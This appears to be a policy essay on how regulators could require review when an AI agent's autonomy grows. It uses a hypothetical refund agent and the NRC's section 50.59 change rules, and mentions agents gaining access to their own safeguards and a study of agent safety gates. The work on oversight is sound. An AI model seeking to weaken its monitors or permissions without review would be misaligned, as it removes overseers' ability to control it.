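| 25 points or more above the last notified version | Second and fourth |
| 25 points or more above the original version | Second, third, fourth and fifth |
| List: a new kind of action without a person's approval | First and third |
| Budget: more than 50 points of increases in a year | Third, fourth and fifth |
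| Approval that expires after three months | None, but the renewal comes just after the third |
| Advance authorisation: up to 40 per cent of refunds and no new powers | Third, fourth and fifth |
| Notice of every change | All five |

If the retailer measures from the last notified version, the second change brings the total to 40 points. It files a notice, and 40 per cent becomes the new baseline. The third change brings the total to only 20 points above that, so the permission to edit payment details goes unreported. The fourth brings it to 40 points above the baseline and requires another notice.

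The FDA's comparison with the last cleared device is the main working example of a baseline that stays fixed between reviews. It requires little beyond good records. But if the baseline never moves, almost every later change exceeds the limit, including a one-point increase in month six. The baseline therefore has to move eventually, preferably after a review rather than just a notice. If nobody reads the retailer's first notice, nobody has judged whether 40 per cent is acceptable, so that figure shouldn't become the new baseline.

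Only the list catches the payment-details permission for being a new power. The budget also stops the third change, but because of the percentage, so it would have let the same permission through in the first month. Advance authorisation catches the permission only if the plan excludes it.

EU regulators already use lists of changes for some medical devices and for bank models. For AI agents, the most useful entries are probably removing the need for a person to approve a kind of action, adding an action that is hard to undo, and giving the agent access to its own safeguards, such as its permissions or monitoring. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests another entry, permission to install tools. This may amount to many permissions at once, because a coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do.

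The wording of a list strongly affects which changes it catches. "Removing a human approval" could cover all five of the retailer's changes, since each lets more refunds through without a person. The table uses a narrower reading that counts only the first refund without approval. If the list covered only irreversible actions, a manager could argue that an edited card number can always be changed back, even though money sent to the wrong account may be gone. Any list also misses growth in powers the agent already has, such as the rise from 60 to 95 per cent.

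A **cumulative budget** adds up all increases over a period, including those in different settings, much as the FAA adds up weight increases. A budget for an agent would be harder to run because someone would have to decide how many points to assign to a higher maximum refund or a new permission. It would also miss any change that had no points assigned to it.

When an approval **expires**, someone has to review the agent even if nobody has reported a change. Reactor licences also expire, but a renewal lasts 20 years and US regulators have proposed 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). An AI agent would need a much shorter period. Even a six-month approval would let the retailer finish all five changes before the first renewal. A shorter period would mean more reviews of agents that have barely changed, which could make renewal a formality.

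**Limits authorised in advance.** Under a plan like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, the retailer could get permission to go up to 40 per cent as long as the rate of wrong refunds stayed below an agreed figure. It could then make the first two changes without waiting. However, the review would take place at the start, when reviewers know least about how the agent will perform, and the retailer would have a reason to ask for generous limits.

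**Notice of every change.** EU air traffic providers already notify their authority of every planned change, and the authority picks which ones to review. Misclassifying a change therefore matters less, but the authority has to connect the notices to detect gradual growth, and its workload rises with the number of changes.

Someone outside the team can apply any of these rules, as the EBA expects when banks classify model changes. An independent classifier has less reason to prefer a low category, but would still pass all five changes under the 25-point limit if they compared each one only with the previous version. The company also has to pay for a second person who understands the system.

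### How US nuclear plants sort their changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines several of these ideas in section 50.59 of its regulations, which dates from 1962. A plant operator may change its plant or procedures without approval unless the change requires amending the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight tests. The operator applies the tests itself by comparing the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would cope with accidents.

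The tests in this table come from eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The equivalents for the refund agent are invented.

| A change needs NRC approval if it would... | Possible equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | The agent pays fraudulent claims more often |
| Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | The check on large refunds fails more often |
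| More than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident or a malfunction (two tests) | A wrong refund can cost more |
| Make a different type of accident possible | The agent can redirect a customer's money |
| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | An error that used to delay a refund now pays a stranger |
| Exceed or alter a design limit that protects a barrier against radioactive release | The agent's spending cap changes |
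| Depart from an established method of evaluation | The retailer changes how it counts wrong refunds |

Four of the tests allow a minimal increase in an existing risk, but no test allows a credible new type of accident. The payment-details permission would therefore probably need approval even if the agent rarely used it.

Before 1999, a change needed approval if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that the agency relaxed this because a strict reading of the probability test had placed a heavy burden on operators without a clear safety benefit. "Minimal" proved hard to define. Travers's *Final Rule* (1999) reports that the commissioners asked for a clearer definition, but the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, said it couldn't offer more definite guidance on frequency and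 likelihood than it already had.

The NRC set a numerical threshold for increases in radiation dose. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit, and doesn't take the dose past the lower guideline that exists for some accidents.

In one of the NRC's examples, a change raises the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident from 50 to 70 rem. The legal limit is 300 rem, and the operator may add up to 10% of the gap between the original dose and the limit, which is 25 rem. The new dose is also below the guideline of 75 rem, so the change doesn't need approval. In another example, the dose to control room staff rises from 4 to 4.5 rem, with a limit of 5 rem. The gap is 1 rem, so the allowed increase is only 0.1 rem and the change needs approval.

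If the remaining margin is the share of refunds that people still decide, this method gives a very different result for the refund agent, and all five changes would need approval. The first change uses up 20 per cent of the margin, the second 25 per cent, the third a third and the fourth half. The fifth is the smallest in percentage points but removes three-quarters of the decisions that people still make.

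### What happens to cumulative effects

The NRC's rule doesn't stop drift entirely, because operators must judge each change against the plant as it now exists, including earlier changes they made without approval. If the retailer handed over exactly 10 per cent of the remaining human decisions each time, the agent would decide 52 per cent of refunds alone after seven changes and 90 per cent after 22, without needing approval for any of them.

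Each step is smaller than the one before, though, and a reactor's legal dose limit doesn't change. NRC staff and the industry agreed on the 10 per cent figure, but in 1999 a committee advising the NRC thought it lacked sufficient justification. The committee also asked how to manage incremental changes.

Other parts of the system make it harder to hide a change. The inspectors' manual, NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), describes a first stage at which operators screen out changes that can't do harm. Any change with even a small harmful effect must go on to a full evaluation, and operators can't offset a deterioration in one respect with an improvement in another.

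Operators must evaluate each part of a change separately unless the parts depend on each other to function. Under this rule, the retailer couldn't have hidden the payment-details permission inside a change described mainly by a percentage. But the rule can miss cumulative drift, because the retailer would also evaluate its five monthly increases one at a time.

The operator must send the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation at least every 24 months. The NRC receives descriptions of many of the smaller changes in one document, whereas the maker of a 510(k) medical device keeps such records in its own files. The report can arrive almost two years after a change, but it gives an official a chance to spot a pattern.

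Travers also recommended treating failure to seek a required approval as a violation if the NRC would have needed a substantial review to accept the change. An operator could then face enforcement even if the change turned out to be safe.

### When automation replaces an operator

Section 50.59 covers procedures as well as equipment, including the actions and response times that the safety report assumes for the plant's staff. Industry guidance adds that operators should treat "replacement of automatic action by manual action (or vice versa)" as adverse, as NRC (2020) noted in a draft reply to public comments. A gain in autonomy of this kind, whatever its size, therefore triggers a full evaluation by the operator. The operator needs the NRC's approval only if the change then meets one of the eight tests.

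The same guidance originally treated every change to the human-machine interface as adverse. As plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones, later guidance let operators judge whether each interface change was adverse. When NRC staff drafted a sentence calling digital interfaces "fundamentally different" from analogue ones, NEI objected that this would bring back the automatic trigger. The staff agreed that the sentence was unclear and revised it. A list of triggers for AI agents could shrink in the same way once companies found some of them expensive to comply with.

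An anonymous commenter asked the NRC to delay the new digital guidance until the Boeing 737 MAX investigations were finished, fearing that plants could install computer controls without any NRC review. NRC staff replied that the FAA had been approving a new design, whereas section 50.59 covers changes to plants that already have a licence. They added that operators must document their reasons and that inspectors check the process periodically. The distinction is fair, but in both systems the regulator depends on the company to recognise when a change is important.

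The staff did agree with the commenter on another point. Draft industry guidance had implied that a malfunction couldn't have a "different result" if no earlier safety analysis had considered it, and the staff found this reasoning inadequate. The retailer might similarly argue that editing payment details raises no new risk because the original review never mentioned them. A rule for AI agents should treat a power that nobody has reviewed as new.

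In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also let operators change some methods of evaluation without approval if they had an acceptable programme for validating their models. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, operators have also had an alternative to the eight tests since June.

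Numerical results could make decisions more consistent. But the 2021 manual tells inspectors not to base an evaluation on a plant's overall risk figure, because a drop in the frequency of one accident could mask a component that has become less reliable. An overall autonomy score could hide a dangerous new permission in the same way.

### Is any autonomy score reliable enough?

Researchers don't agree on what such a score should measure. According to *Defining AI Agents*, existing scales grade an agent by the tasks it performs, by its role towards the user, or by the role left to the user. An agent can therefore appear to have changed on one scale but not on another.

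*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* proposes a scale whose lowest level covers systems that can carry out a single automated task. The refund agent could arguably stay at that level while its share of decisions rose from 20 to 95 per cent, because it would still be doing one task. It might move up only when it started editing payment details.

The scale that Feng and colleagues propose would probably miss the increase too. Their fourth level, at which the agent returns to a person for approval, could describe the refund agent both at the start, when a person approves everything, and at the end, when only the hardest cases go to a person. These placements are inferences, but they suggest that five levels are too coarse to serve as reporting thresholds for gradual growth.

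Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, each for a given model, set of instructions, tools and environment. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data so that other developers and agents could read it. Having an outside body classify the agent, rather than its developer, is a real advantage. But if all five of the retailer's versions counted as level four, a level-four certificate would allow them all.

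A more detailed approach is to inspect the software that connects a model to its tools and controls when it acts. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score this code on the agent's possible impact and on human oversight in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. The method doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheaper and safer than testing the agent in operation, and a company could repeat it after every change. It could detect changes to approval steps and permissions written into the code, but not informal changes in how people use them.

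*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes two effects of a change instead of using a single score. Some changes mean that someone should check the agent's authorisation again. For example, if a new kind of fraud made the retailer's test results out of date, someone would need to check the authorisation even though the agent was the same. A change is "authority-material" only if that check alters what the agent may do. Whether a change matters depends on the setting, so no standard list can cover every case.

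Companies also need a way to predict the effects of a change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays an agent's past work as if the proposed change had already been in place. The paper tests this on two versions of a safety gate that refuses some of an agent's commands but lets it try again. A log of 7,200 past runs wasn't enough to decide on either version, because it didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved points led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

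The result is encouraging for companies that want to tighten controls cheaply, but less so for those that want to add autonomy, because old logs may not show how an agent would use a power it never had. For example, the retailer's records couldn't show how the agent would edit payment details. The method also assumes that nothing else changes, but fraudsters might adapt once they learned that no person was checking.

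An overall autonomy score isn't ready to be used for a legal threshold, but some of its components are, at least for a particular agent in a particular job. A retailer can measure the share of refunds its agent decides without approval, state the largest payment the agent can make and list the agent's permissions. A rule would have to define these measures carefully. If the agent decides 95 per cent of refunds but people decide the largest ones, the agent's share of the money refunded could be much lower, and the retailer could report whichever figure looked better.

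### Would reviewers get too many notices?

If 1,000 retailers used agents like this one, a regulator would receive 5,000 notices in five months under a duty to report every change, and 2,000 under the 25-point limit measured from the last notified version. Bank supervisors in the EU already had more model changes to approve than they could handle quickly, and an AI regulator that received too many notices could have the same problem.

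Reviewers could also suffer from approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, recommends making it easier to see an action's consequences and whether it can be undone. Notices to a regulator could likewise start with the total increase in autonomy since the last review and any new action that is hard to undo.

The best way to avoid overloading the regulator is to let companies report an agent's minor changes in batches, as reactor operators do. An independent team inside the company or an outside auditor could also review some agents, such as one that handles refunds, so that the regulator can concentrate on agents that can injure people or disrupt important services. This is weaker than approval by the regulator, but a regulator that received thousands of filings about refund agents would probably approve most of them without much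 thought.

### Would reviews delay safety fixes?

The nuclear industry's experience with digital controls suggests that slow rules are a serious concern, because they can leave a plant with old equipment. The NRC endorsed guidance on part of the problem in 2018, after more than three years and more than 50 public meetings, according to NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*. NEI represents the companies that wanted the upgrades, and this was the time needed to settle the guidance, not to review a single change.

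A rule for AI agents can avoid much of the delay by letting companies tighten safeguards immediately and report the change later. The NRC is stricter about design limits for barriers against radioactive release. Changing one requires approval even if the new limit is more cautious, because these limits are so fundamental to the plant's design. Requiring approval for such changes seems excessive for most agents, since quickly reducing an agent's permissions may be the best response to an incident.

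Some fixes add autonomy, such as letting an agent block suspicious payments without waiting for a person. A company could make an urgent change like this at once, on condition that it lapsed unless it was reviewed within, say, 30 days. A useful precedent for less urgent changes is the NRC's practice of letting operators install and test some equipment at their own risk before it approves the equipment's use. The retailer could similarly let the agent draft changes to payment details, but not carry them out, while the retailer waited for a decision.

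### Would companies learn to stay below the limit?

Companies would probably split a large increase in autonomy into smaller changes if the reporting limit applied to each change separately. Measuring the total increase since the last review removes most of the benefit of splitting, but companies could still file frequent notices to keep moving the baseline. This wouldn't work if the baseline moved only after someone had reviewed the whole agent.

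A moving baseline can also put cautious operators at a disadvantage. Some commenters on the NRC's 1998 proposal pointed out that if a plant made a change that lowered the dose from an accident, a later increase might need approval only because of that improvement. Similarly, a retailer that cut its agent's share from 40 to 20 per cent after a bad week might need a new review to go back. If the baseline stays at the last reviewed version, the retailer can return to 40 per cent without a new review, unless the bad week showed that the original approval was a mistake.

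A company might also ask for 95 per cent at the start and never reach a threshold again. This is mostly an improvement, since the reviewer can see how far the company plans to go. The reviewer could approve 40 per cent and require evidence before allowing more.

### The combination that holds up best

The rules that best survive these objections would require a company to get a review before its agent took a new kind of action without approval, gained a power that was hard to undo, or got access to its own safeguards. They would also require one when the agent's existing powers had grown by a set amount since the last review. The company would log smaller changes and submit the log periodically. Someone outside the team would check the categories and choose the higher one in doubtful cases, and every approval would expire.

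With a 25-point limit, the refund agent would need three reviews. The first change would need one because the agent would be paying refunds without approval for the first time. The third would need one because of the payment-details permission, and that review would set a new baseline of 60 per cent. The fifth would need one because it would take the agent 35 points above that baseline. The second and fourth changes would go into the log.

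If a regulator could adopt only two of these rules, it should choose the list and the cumulative limit, because each makes up for the other's main weakness. The 25-point figure has no more scientific basis than the NRC's 10 per cent. A regulator would have to set a limit for each use and adjust it as evidence came in. An agent that controls a ventilator would need a much lower limit than one that pays refunds.

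The hardest problem is a human check that has become a formality. A retailer could have a person approve every refund but allow only three seconds per case. The AI system would still score zero on every measure of autonomy, and no limit or list would catch the problem, because nothing on record would have changed. When the AI system's own approval came up for renewal, a reviewer could test the human check by adding some plainly wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many the person stopped.
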